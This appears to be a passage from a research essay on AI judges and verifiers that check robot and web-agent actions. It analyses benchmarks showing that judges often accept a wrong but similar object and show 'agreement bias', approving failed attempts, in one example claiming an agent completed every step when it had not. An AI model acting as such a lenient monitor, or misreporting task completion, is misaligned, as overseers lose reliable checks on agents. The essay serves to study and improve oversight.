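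It is harder to tell how similar the wrong objects were to the right ones, because the language model that chose them for the plans could pick anything in view. If many of them were dissimilar, the rate for similar objects could be well above 37%.

The way the language model made the swaps may also have helped Guardian. It changed one element of the plan and left the other steps unchanged, so if a plan mentioned an object twice, the altered version could have the robot pick up a fork and put down a spoon. A judge can catch that mismatch without reading the instruction. The knife plan had no such clue after its first line.

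Pacaud and colleagues fine-tuned Guardian on failures made by the same procedure as the test failures, and about 87% of the test examples come from the same two collections as its training data, though with different tasks or environments. Most judges lack this advantage, yet Guardian still missed more than a third of the wrong objects in plans.

A second test of plan checking covers a similar error, but not the same one. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) used 100 episodes from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. The episodes contain 1,408 actions, and annotators marked those that were unnecessary or contradictory and noted any that were missing. Four language models then read each goal and list of actions, without images, and flagged the faults.

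| Judge | Faults missed | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 20% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 26% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 100% |
| Hand-written rules | 78% | 71% |

When a second model revised the plan after each round of criticism and the judge read it again, the best pairing missed only 10%. These results are respectable, but most of the faults are not substitutions. The examples include switching off a microwave that was never on, and slicing bread without assembling the sandwich. Hariharan and colleagues quote only one example of a judge catching an irrelevant object, a remote control that someone picked up during a cooking task. A remote control is very different from a cooking utensil, and the judge only had to notice that the recipe didn't need one. They don't report how often the judges caught an object that was nearly right.

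### Overall scores hide the rate

Navasardyan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of outcome judges. They gave 13 judges the 2,197 recorded attempts in FailBench, which come from 14 public sources and include 1,176 failures. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or constructed afterwards. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

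Only one of the 14 sources contributes a fixed number of wrong-object failures. This is bdv2fail, which Navasardyan and colleagues drew from Guardian's own test data. It has 50 successes, 25 attempts with the wrong object and 25 with the wrong place or state. The judge sees one image from the start of each attempt and one from the end. The balanced accuracies on this part were:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on bdv2fail |
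|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.71 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 0.70 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 |
| The other six | 0.46 to 0.55 |

Guardian's first place reflects its training on data from the same collection. It averaged only 0.63 over the whole benchmark.

These scores are a poor measure of how often judges accept wrong objects. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash accepted all 50 successes. Its balanced accuracy of 0.79 would then mean that it rejected 29 of the 50 failures (58%). Those 29 could include all 25 wrong objects and 4 wrong places, or 4 wrong objects and all 25 wrong places. Its false acceptance rate for wrong objects could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 84%.

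After looking through some of the judges' mistakes, Navasardyan and colleagues write that the judges mostly catch semantic failures, such as acting on the wrong object or on one of the wrong colour, but mostly miss physical failures, such as a grasp that slips. They call this a reading of the samples, not a measurement. They examined a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and most of those they examined came from one judge, Gemma-4-31B.

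Another reason for caution is that their impression comes from looking at errors. If a benchmark contains few wrong objects, few of the judges' errors will involve them, even if the judges accept most wrong objects. Still, the impression fits Guardian's results on executed actions, where wrong objects were easier to catch than wrong places.

Newer judges get higher scores on some tests. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, gave three recent models four frames from each of 268 attempts by a low-cost robot arm. Balanced accuracy was 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 92.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 91.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. On 459 attempts from a more varied set of robots and laboratories, it was 77.8%, 79.1% and 73.9% respectively. Chen counts carrying out the wrong task as a failure but doesn't break the results down by type of failure, so these models' false acceptance rate for wrong objects is unknown.

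### The right movement with the wrong object

Another way to test a judge is to show it a competent action that doesn't match the instruction. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving half of its recordings of successful robot actions a different instruction. In the simulated set, CALVIN, the new instruction came from the same category of task as the original, so a recording of a robot lifting a red block might carry the instruction "lift the blue block".

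The false acceptance rate can be calculated from the reported precision, the share of approvals that were right, and recall, the share of right pairs that the judge approved. The figures for CALVIN fit a test set of 106 right pairs and 97 wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a recall of 92.45%, so it approved 98 of the right pairs. Its precision was 63.23%, so it approved 155 pairs in total. The other 57 approvals were wrong, which means it accepted 59% of the 97 wrong pairs.

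The table gives the same calculation for each judge with a single outside camera. DROID is a set of real-robot recordings, with 138 right pairs and 138 wrong ones.

| Judge | CALVIN: wrong pairs accepted | CALVIN: right pairs rejected | DROID: wrong pairs accepted | DROID: right pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 75% | 2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 8% | 10% | 52% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 66% | 41% | 62% | 30% |
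| I-FailSense | 13% | 6% | 21% | 37% |

GPT-4o has the lowest false acceptance rates, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Qwen accepted most of the wrong pairs in one set and few in the other, where it rejected more of the correct pairs. A false acceptance rate means little without the false rejection rate, and both can vary between datasets for the same model. I-FailSense, which Grislain and colleagues trained on pairs of this kind, did well on both measures in CALVIN and less well on real recordings.

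These rates also combine wrong-object errors with other errors. Some of the wrong instructions in CALVIN changed the object, but others changed the direction, as when the robot turned the right block the wrong way, and Grislain and colleagues pool the two. They also tested I-FailSense on 400 other failures, about 60 of which (15%) involved a wrong object. It caught 89% of the 400 and missed about 44, so it could have missed most of the wrong objects.

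The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues isolates the wrong-object error. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the wrong-object failure was to pull the upper drawer, which was already partly open. The simulator recorded which drawer moved. The judge was Robometer, a reward model that watches an attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. Its developers' training method counts an attempt as a success when this probability exceeds 0.6. By that test, Robometer passed 89% of the wrong-drawer attempts, compared with 73% of the attempts that opened the right drawer.

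This was hard to see in Robometer's overall accuracy. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on attempts by a policy that had not yet trained against any reward model. It was 0.539 when they compared successes only with wrong-drawer attempts.

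The overall figure is an average of two others, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so λ is 14.1/82.8, or about 0.17. Solving for the last term gives an AUROC of about 0.91 for the other failures. Robometer was good at recognising when the robot had achieved nothing, but close to chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. Failures of the first kind were about five times as common.

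The case is extreme because the drawers differ mainly in position and the robot's movements look much the same for both. It also covers only one task and one pair of objects. But it contradicts any general rule that judges catch wrong objects once they can see the result.

Judges can also accept the wrong object when the two objects are less alike. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the robot was told to put an onion in a big pot, but it put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. On a scale of 1 to 5, one model gave the attempt a 4 and three gave it a 5. The model that *TrustRoboReward* introduces gave it a 1. The paper uses the example to demonstrate that model's advantage, so, like the knife example, it can't be used to estimate how often judges make this mistake.

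In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two of the four lenient models partly on successful recordings paired with near-miss instructions, but that training evidently didn't prevent this error.

### Names and descriptions

In the knife example, the instruction described the spatula instead of naming it. Singhi and colleagues report how often their robot completed its task for several kinds of wording, with no verifier, an untrained verifier and one they fine-tuned. The numbers below are the percentages of tasks completed with their main policy.

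| Instructions | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR: reworded | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| LangR: object described, often by its look | 59 | 48 | 62 |
| LangR: object described by context | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| EB-ALFRED: Common Sense | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| EB-ALFRED: Visual Appearance | 48 | 46 | 41 |

In the second row, for instructions like "yellow curved fruit", the robot completed 11 fewer tasks in 100 when an untrained verifier was added. The verifier made no difference on instructions that were only reworded. One explanation is that it approved objects that fitted the description loosely.

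However, these are success rates, not acceptance rates, and the drop could have other causes. The verifier might have rejected the right fruit instead of accepting the wrong one. Besides adding a verifier, the comparison also changed how the policy produced its answers. Without a verifier, the policy gave its single most likely answer, while the verifier had to choose from 16 answers sampled at random, and random sampling produces more bad answers.

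The steady 98% doesn't show that the verifier was good at judging names, either. The policy succeeded on nearly all of those tasks by itself, so most of the 16 candidates were probably right. Picking one at random might have scored almost as well.

The other rows are not evidence of a general weakness on descriptions. "Flipping tool" describes an object by its use, so it is more like "a sports object" in the context group or the rewordings in the Common Sense group. The untrained verifier barely changed success in either group. The trained verifier lowered success on Visual Appearance from 48% to 41% with this policy, but raised it with all three larger policies that Singhi and colleagues tried, in one case from 32% to 47%.

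### A test that changes only the object

The results suggest that judges usually catch a wrong object that is out of place or visibly different, and often miss one that fits the plan or does the same job in the picture. For example, judges caught the remote control but missed the upper drawer. But those two objects come from different tests, with different judges and kinds of evidence, so the difference may have another cause. A test of whether similarity matters would change only the object, in steps from very similar to the correct one to very different from it.

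No published test of robot judges seems to do this. The closest is a second task from Luo and colleagues, in which the robot has to stack a bright red cube and the decoy is either blue or a slightly different red. That gives two degrees of similarity, but only in colour, since all the objects are cubes.

A fuller version could start from the spatula task. The judge would read the same instruction, see the same image and rule on one of five actions:

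| Proposed action | How close the object is | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| find a Spatula | the requested object | yes |
| find a Ladle | a utensil for handling cooked food | no |
| find a Knife | another kitchen utensil | no |
| find a Mug | a kitchen object but not a utensil | no |
| find a RemoteControl | not a kitchen object | no |

Researchers should fix the order before anyone sees a verdict, for example by asking people to rate how similar each pair of objects is. Separate ratings for looks, category and use would help, because these can differ. A knife may look more like a spatula than a ladle does, but work less well as one. For the reasons given in the previous section, people should also check that none of the wrong objects would be an acceptable answer.

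Each instruction would have two versions, one using the object's name ("spatula") and one using a description ("flipping tool"). All five objects should be in the room, or the judge could reject the remote control because there isn't one. If the judge normally reads the policy's rationale, the test should either leave it out or use the same sentences every time, changing only the object's name. Otherwise, a more persuasive rationale for the knife than for the mug could be mistaken for an effect of similarity.

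For judges of finished attempts, it is easiest to keep the recording and change the instruction, as Lee and colleagues did for their training data and their benchmark. A recording of a robot moving a spoon could be paired with instructions to move a fork, a cup or a sponge. They used their benchmark to test 22 models on 2,831 recordings, but their main measure is the average distance between the model's score and the right one, which combines results for wrong instructions and half-finished attempts. A graded test would report the share accepted at each step. The alternatives would again have to be in view, so that the judge couldn't reject "move the fork" just because no fork was visible.

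Invented substitutions might differ from the ones robots really make, so it would help to add some real ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests agents rather than their judges, found 90 cases in which an agent settled on a similar-looking object nearby, such as a toy apple when it couldn't identify the real one.

The result would be a curve for each judge showing its acceptance rate against distance from the right object, starting with the rate for the right object itself. The starting point would identify judges that, like GPT-4o in the CALVIN test, look strict about wrong objects but also reject most of the right ones. A steadily falling curve would mean that similar objects are harder to reject, while a flat one would mean that the judge approves the same share of actions whatever the object is.

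About 360 instructions would be enough for the test to measure an acceptance rate of 37% to within 5 points. With five objects and two wordings for each, the test would require 3,600 verdicts, as many as Singhi and colleagues' verifier produces in 45 steps of a robot's work.

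## Do judges go by the likeness between objects?

The simplest explanation for the knife verdict is that the verifier accepted the knife because it is similar to a spatula, and checked nothing else. The way language models represent words gives good support for this. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training to predict text better. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. People wash spatulas and knives, keep them in drawers and cook with them, so the two words share many contexts. A judge that only checks whether an action roughly fits the request would accept a knife and reject a remote control.

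The same explanation could apply to images, because models turn them into vectors too. It also fits the verifier's rationale, which doesn't address whether anyone flips food with a knife.

### What makes two words close

Suppose someone counts how often the names of three objects appear near four other words in a collection of text (the numbers are invented):

| | "kitchen" | "flip" | "cut" | "television" |
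|---|---|---|---|---|
| **spatula** | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **knife** | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **remote control** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

(The remote control appears near "flip" because people flip through channels.)

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. All three vectors here have length 9. For the spatula, for example, √(8² + 4² + 1² + 0²) = 9. The similarities are:

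- spatula and knife: (64 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 81 = 0.89
- spatula and remote control: (8 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 81 = 0.30

A judge that accepted everything above 0.8 would accept the knife. But the vectors also contain the information needed to reject it. Most of the similarity comes from the "kitchen" column. Without that column, the similarity falls to 8/17, or 0.47, because spatulas go with flipping and knives with cutting. The similarity between the objects makes the mistake possible, but whether a judge makes it depends on which differences it uses.

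Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled entries. A modern language model also recalculates each word's vector from the words around it, so "knife" can have one vector in a sentence about pancakes and another in a sentence about bread.

### Swapping one word in a sentence

Close vectors did cause errors in older models. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, 2018) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took sentences from the models' training data and changed one word or short phrase. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". The two sentences are supposed to describe the same event, so the right answer is "contradiction". A judge's task is similar when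 the instruction has "spoon" and the action has "ladle".

The test has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions. Crowdworkers checked them all. These are the percentages of right answers on an ordinary test and on the swaps:

| | Ordinary test | One-word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 |
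| People (estimated) | 87.7 | 94.1 |

People found the swaps easier than the ordinary test, but the first three models did much worse on them. KIM is a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a hand-built database of how words are related. A simple rule that looked up the two words in WordNet and ignored the rest of the sentence got 85.8%.

Glockner and colleagues then sorted the contradictions by the cosine similarity of the swapped words. Decomposable Attention, which used a fixed list of word vectors, was right on 46.2% of the pairs whose similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6. Its accuracy fell steadily as similarity rose, to 20.2% for pairs above 0.9. This is what the likeness explanation predicts, but a wrong answer could be "neither" as well as "follows", so the error rates are not quite false acceptance rates.

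Other results from the same test show that models can learn to tell close words apart. The three models without WordNet caught between 85% and 96% of swapped colours, such as red for blue, but only 31% to 43% of swapped vegetables, such as a tomato for a potato. Colour words are close to one another, as vegetable words are, but they appear far more often in the training data. ESIM was right on 40.2% of swaps it had never seen as a contradiction in training, and on 91.4% of those it had seen five to nine times.

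That could matter for the knife. Singhi and colleagues trained their verifier on invented mistakes, which may have replaced one spoon-like object with another more often than they replaced a flipping tool with a knife. Counting both kinds of swap in the training data would be an easy check.

The models from 2018 were small and specialised, so their scores are no guide to how often a current language model would miss the same swaps.

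### The Moses illusion

People also miss wrong words that resemble the right ones. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants in that study fell for 52% of such questions. The wrong name has to be plausible, since the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead. When Speckmann and Unkelbach printed "can't say" among the possible answers, their own participants still fell for 49% of the faulty questions. Paying people for correct answers helped only a little.

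The usual explanation is partial matching. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe a reader who compares the question with what is in memory and accepts it if enough of the two overlaps. Readers sometimes accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures, but Nixon has too little in common with the story to be accepted.

They also summarise experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991) that count against the other explanations. People who missed the wrong name had spent at least as long reading it as people who noticed it, so they hadn't skipped over it. Studying the true facts beforehand didn't help people notice the error. Participants found it easier to answer the gist of a question than to report its faults, which would be odd if they were noticing the faults and politely ignoring them.

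The Moses question involves two kinds of likeness. Moses resembles Noah, and he also fits a question about animals and an ark. A page about Reder's research at Carnegie Mellon University emphasises the second, attributing the missed mismatch to strong priming by the rest of the question. A knife likewise resembles a spatula and fits an instruction about a cooking session, so a judge could check only that the action involves a kitchen utensil and a sensible first step.

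### Do language models fall for it?

Early judges did go by the likeness between objects. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) had assistants write 50 new questions that each contained a false detail. One asked about the artist who designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", though it is in Barcelona. An answer counted as missing the error only if the model gave the right fact when asked about it separately.

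| | Fell for the trap | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 72% | 18% |
| People | 64% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | – | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | – | 88% |

GPT-3 missed many errors even though it had the facts needed to detect them. When the researchers told it to "check the question for invalid assumptions", it detected 54% of the errors instead of 18%. If the right and wrong words had vectors too close for the model to distinguish, the instruction could hardly have helped so much.

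However, all 50 questions were faulty, so a model that had simply become readier to object would also have improved. Kamas and colleagues found this greater readiness to object in people. Their participants first studied the relevant facts, with either the key name or the answer in capitals. When "NOAH" was in capitals, they later missed 24% of the faulty questions, compared with 33% when "TWO" was in capitals, but they also answered fewer of the sound questions correctly (90% instead of 94%). Their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

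A judge can err in the same two ways. It might confuse a knife with a spatula because they are alike, or it might tend to say yes to everything, however alike or different the objects are.

To separate them, a test has to vary how close the wrong word is to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) did this with questions such as which comic strip Snoopy appears in. Snoopy is a dog, but some versions called him a cat, which is close, and others a mouse, which is more distant. The models were supposed to answer "wrong" if they noticed an error.

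An early ChatGPT objected to 13% of the close substitutes and 17% of the distant ones, so likeness made only a small difference. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Cai and colleagues left out examples that had appeared in earlier research papers. Vicuna, a smaller model, objected to about 2% of either kind. Both models missed most of the errors even when the wrong word was distant, so most of their misses must have had a cause other than likeness.

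ChatGPT did much worse here than in Hagendorff and colleagues' test, possibly because the questions and instructions were different. Language models do not share every human weakness of this kind. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three other illusions and found no consistent human-like effect.

All of these models are old. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes answering "two" to the Moses question as a habit of early or smaller models. But the verifier that accepted the knife is small, with about 3 billion parameters, so the older results may be more relevant to it than to the largest current models. Later models also still go along with false assumptions more generally. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) studied this with prompts about well-known politicians, though a false assumption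 need not involve a near neighbour.

### Look-alikes in pictures

Likeness between images is a more obvious source of error when a robot has to find one particular object among several of the same kind. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) studies requests like "bring my cup", which an ordinary robot policy treats as "bring a cup". In one simulated test, with the user's object and two look-alikes in view, the unaided policy succeeded on 34% of attempts on average, which is about chance. Adding a detailed written description of the object raised this to 45%.

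Their solution uses about five photographs of the user's cup. A detector finds every cup in the camera image, and a vision model turns each detected cup and each photograph into a vector. The system matches each photograph to the cup with the highest cosine similarity and selects the cup with the most matches. It then colours that cup red in the camera image and changes the instruction to "the red cup". Average success in the same test rose to 62%.

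Sometimes a look-alike scores higher than the user's own cup, and the system then colours the wrong one for the whole attempt. In two sets of tests with a single camera, this and other errors in locating the object together caused failures in about 5% and 4% of attempts. Setups with three cameras had more trouble, because the system chose an object separately in each camera's view and could choose different ones. These mismatches caused failures in about 23% of attempts in simulation and 16% with a real robot.

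These results show that similarity can tell near-identical objects apart quite well. It works best with several photographs. With a single photograph, one robot moved the right object in 60% of attempts instead of 84%, and another in 74% instead of 94%.

The system also has an advantage over many judges because it compares all the cups and picks the closest match, so it chooses a look-alike only if that cup scores higher than the right one. Singhi and colleagues' verifier judges one candidate at a time, so it can accept a look-alike even when the right object would have scored higher.

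Another of Lee, Mo and Han's experiments suggests that recognising an object and acting on it are separate problems. They taught a vision-language model a new word for each user's object, and the model was then right more than 95% of the time about whether the object was in a picture. But when they gave the same word to the robot policy, the policy succeeded on only 46% of attempts in the three-object test. Some of those failures may have been clumsy movements, but in others the policy's attention drifted to a similar object as the robot moved.

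Visual likeness probably had little to do with the knife verdict, however. Singhi and colleagues also trained a version of their verifier that received no camera image. The robot completed 47.5% of the EB-ALFRED tasks with this version and 49% with the original, and there was no difference on LangR. The version without images still had some information about the scene, because the policy's rationale often describes it. Still, if likeness misled the original verifier, it was probably likeness between words.

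### The ladle problem

Likeness alone did not decide the verdicts, because the verifier rejected a ladle in place of a spoon but accepted a knife in place of a spatula. A ladle is essentially a large, deep spoon with a long handle, so it is more like a spoon than a knife is like a spatula.

Likeness could still plausibly mislead a judge that is working out what a description means. The ladle may have been the easier case because its instruction named the spoon, while the other instruction only described the spatula. The vector for "flipping tool" might be about as close to "knife" as to "spatula". But the verifier also rejected the armchair when the instruction only described the sofa, and armchairs and sofas are very similar.

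Likeness between objects may still make a false acceptance more likely without guaranteeing one. A few single verdicts could not refute this weaker version of the explanation. The best evidence for it from robot judges is the drawer experiment, but those drawers looked alike, so the result may not apply to judges that compare words.

### What a fair test would hold constant

The graded substitution test in the previous section would show whether acceptance falls as objects become less alike. It would not show which kind of likeness matters, because a knife both resembles a spatula and belongs in a kitchen. A remote control does neither. Two more objects would separate these:

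| | Belongs in a cooking session | Doesn't belong |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles a spatula** | knife | paint scraper |
| **Doesn't resemble one** | saucepan | remote control |

If judges make these errors because the wrong object resembles the requested one, they should accept the paint scraper more often than the saucepan. If the setting causes the errors, as the priming account of the Moses illusion suggests, judges should accept the saucepan more often.

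The wrong objects should also have appeared as mistakes about equally often in the judge's training data. Otherwise the judge might reject the saucepan only because that data contained many wrongly chosen saucepans. Researchers could measure how alike the objects are using both the judge's own vectors, taken from the full instruction, and people's ratings, since the two may not agree.

Reading more rationales can't replace such a test because, as the lettuce case suggested, a verifier's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

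Editing a rationale would be more informative. The verifier writes its reasons before its verdict, so researchers could change "i.e., a knife" to "i.e., a spatula" in the rationale's first sentence and let the verifier continue from there. If it then usually answered no, the verdict would depend on that reading of the instruction. To find out why the verifier wrote "a knife", they would still have to change its input, including the policy's seven mentions of a knife.

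## Do judges adopt the agent's reading of the instruction?

The verifier had already read a plan to find, wash and deliver a knife before it wrote about the flipping tool. It may have adopted the policy's interpretation of what the user wanted without ever comparing a knife with a spatula. If so, the similarity between the two utensils did not affect the verdict.

A judge can also agree with an agent without copying it. It might approve most proposals, whether or not a rationale comes with them. Or the judge and the agent might lack the same piece of knowledge, such as what a flipping tool is, and make the same mistake independently.

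### A verifier without pictures

Singhi and colleagues trained a version of the verifier without camera images, and it did about as well as the original. Its score on EB-ALFRED was 47.5%, compared with 49% for the original. That is a difference of four or five tasks in 300, less than the 2-point spread they report across repeated runs.

The researchers suspect that the test tasks include few cases, such as partly hidden objects, in which a judge would need the picture. If the judge receives the policy's description of the scene instead of the picture, much of its information about the kitchen comes from the same text that is meant to justify the action.

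But this doesn't show that the verifier accepted what the policy wrote. The verifier also had the instruction, and it could recognize that a ladle is not a spoon without seeing an image. A model that never receives images also learns to do without them, while the original verifier may have used them. Keeping the image and removing the rationale would reveal more about copying, but Singhi and colleagues don't report that experiment.

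The verifier's training data should have discouraged it from copying the agent's reading of the instruction. OpenAI's o3 invented the mistakes in the data, under instructions to begin each one with the agent misinterpreting the task and to write the agent's reasoning as if the agent believed it. The verifier therefore trained on many confident misreadings labeled "incorrect", such as the claim that a wine bottle can double as a vase. Right and wrong actions were equally common in the data, so a verifier that accepted every action would have been wrong half the time. The training seems to have worked in the armchair case, where the verifier rejected the policy's reading.

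### The same model on both sides

Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned the policy and the verifier from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, so that only the training data would differ. If that model has a poor grasp of the phrase "flipping tool", the verifier is a poor check on the policy. The policy's output gives some reason to suspect this. It chose a knife as the "flipping utensil" with no earlier knife to copy, so the error can arise from the instruction alone. But the policy samples its answers at random, so one knife could be due to chance.

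The verifier's training may also have taught it to state confidently which object a description refers to, even when it can't tell which one is meant. When o3 wrote the explanations in the training data, it could see the successful attempt, so it could tell which object the instruction meant, and the prompt asked it to name the object the agent should have targeted. The verifier learned to imitate these explanations without seeing the successful attempt. The words "i.e., a knife" have this confident tone, but so does the correct statement that the lounging spot was the sofa.

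If shared gaps were the main problem, the verifier should be more useful to policies built on other models. Singhi and colleagues' results for the Common Sense group, where instructions describe objects indirectly, allow a rough check:

| Policy | Success without the verifier | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (same base model) | 40% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (same family) | 38% | 39% |
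| Gemma-3-27B | 24% | 29% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 26% | 36% |

The two Qwen policies gained 6 points and 1 point, and the other two gained 5 and 10. This slightly supports the idea, but the group has only 50 tasks, so each task is worth 2 points. The three larger policies also had no household training, so their mistakes may have been easier to catch.

Andrade and colleagues describe a clearer case of a shared weakness, where a judge can repeat an agent's mistake without trusting the agent. A web task required the agent to count the items in a picture. The agent miscounted, and the judge miscounted too and approved the answer.

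A judge from another family isn't necessarily a better check, though. Andrade and colleagues had several models judge the same web attempts, all by an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of the failed attempts, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1, 49% for Qwen3-32B and 42% for Llama 4 Maverick, so judging its own model's work didn't obviously handicap it. The older, weaker Gemini 2.0 rejected only 28%.

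### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues use the term agreement bias for a judge's tendency to approve agent behaviour whether or not it is right. They measured it on about 1,300 attempts at computer tasks. Most came from VisualWebArena, a set of imitation shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, where the agent succeeded 47% of the time. The rest came from OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs. A different agent succeeded 22% of the time there.

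Each judge read the task and a sequence of screenshots and actions, then answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as approval. Oracle scripts supplied the right answers. These are the results for some of the 14 judges:

| Judge | Failures rejected (true negative rate) | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% |
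| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% |

Most of these judges accepted nearly every success and about half of the failures. GPT-5 was only slightly biased towards approval, accepting 22% of the failures and rejecting 14% of the successes.

Andrade and colleagues showed the judges only the agent's actions, not its reasoning or any other text that came directly from it. Copying the agent's rationale therefore can't be the whole cause of false acceptances, though it could still add to them when a rationale is present, as in the knife case. An action can also reveal the agent's interpretation by itself. For example, "find a Knife" shows the judge that the agent took the flipping tool to be a knife.

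The tasks also differ from fetching utensils. Many of the failures were incomplete attempts, such as putting a product in the basket without comparing prices, and a judge that misses a skipped step won't necessarily accept a wrong object.

### Why more votes and more reasoning didn't help

Andrade and colleagues then tried to cure the bias by running the judge differently. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks:

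| How the judge ran | Failures rejected | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 44% | 91% |
| Written reasoning, then verdict | 47% | 90% |
| Written reasoning, only two possible verdicts | 36% | 90% |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 48% | 92% |
| Model's built-in thinking mode | 55% | 90% |
| Thinking mode, majority of eight | 55% | 91% |
| Written reasoning and a web search tool | 44% | 92% |

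Voting removes errors that vary at random from one verdict to the next. It can't remove an error that the judge makes most of the time. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of rejecting a particular wrong action each time it rules. The chance that at least three of five independent verdicts reject the action is

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32

so the majority does worse than a single verdict. With a 60% chance of rejection, the majority would be right 68% of the time. In Andrade and colleagues' samples, the average chance of a correct verdict on a failed web attempt was 48%, so voting had little to work with.

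VeGAS's five verdicts per candidate make the score steadier, but if the verifier usually interprets "flipping tool" as a knife, the knife will still score consistently high.

Written reasoning helped only slightly because the judges often used it to justify approval. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer" and put the first result in the basket. The judge wrote that this was the cheapest one and that the agent had completed every step, although the agent had neither compared prices nor paid.

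The drop from 47% to 36% with only two possible verdicts matters for robot judges because many of them must answer yes or no. Without a middle option, the judge apparently counted many doubtful attempts as successes. Singhi and colleagues' verifier also answers yes or no, but it was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong actions, which may offset this tendency.

### Newer judges and the agent's text

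*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges, including several released in 2026, on 1,019 attempts at web, desktop and phone tasks. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The hard subset has 284 attempts, 70% of which are failures, and the labellers had disagreed on most of the attempts in it.

| Judge | Failures rejected | Successes accepted | Failures rejected, hard subset |
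|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 90% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 97% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46% | Nearly 100% | 2% |

The top three judges had almost no bias towards approval. The bias was strongest in the small and older models, and the verifier that accepted the knife is smaller than any judge in the table. Across all judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. For the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one, partly because the full set has more failures than successes.

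Unlike Andrade and colleagues, Sun and colleagues gave their judges the agent's reasoning, then tested the judges without it. The judges normally saw the last five screenshots and the agent's thoughts and actions from every step. Removing only the thoughts changed 11.6% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing both thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the same judge was run twice with some randomness.

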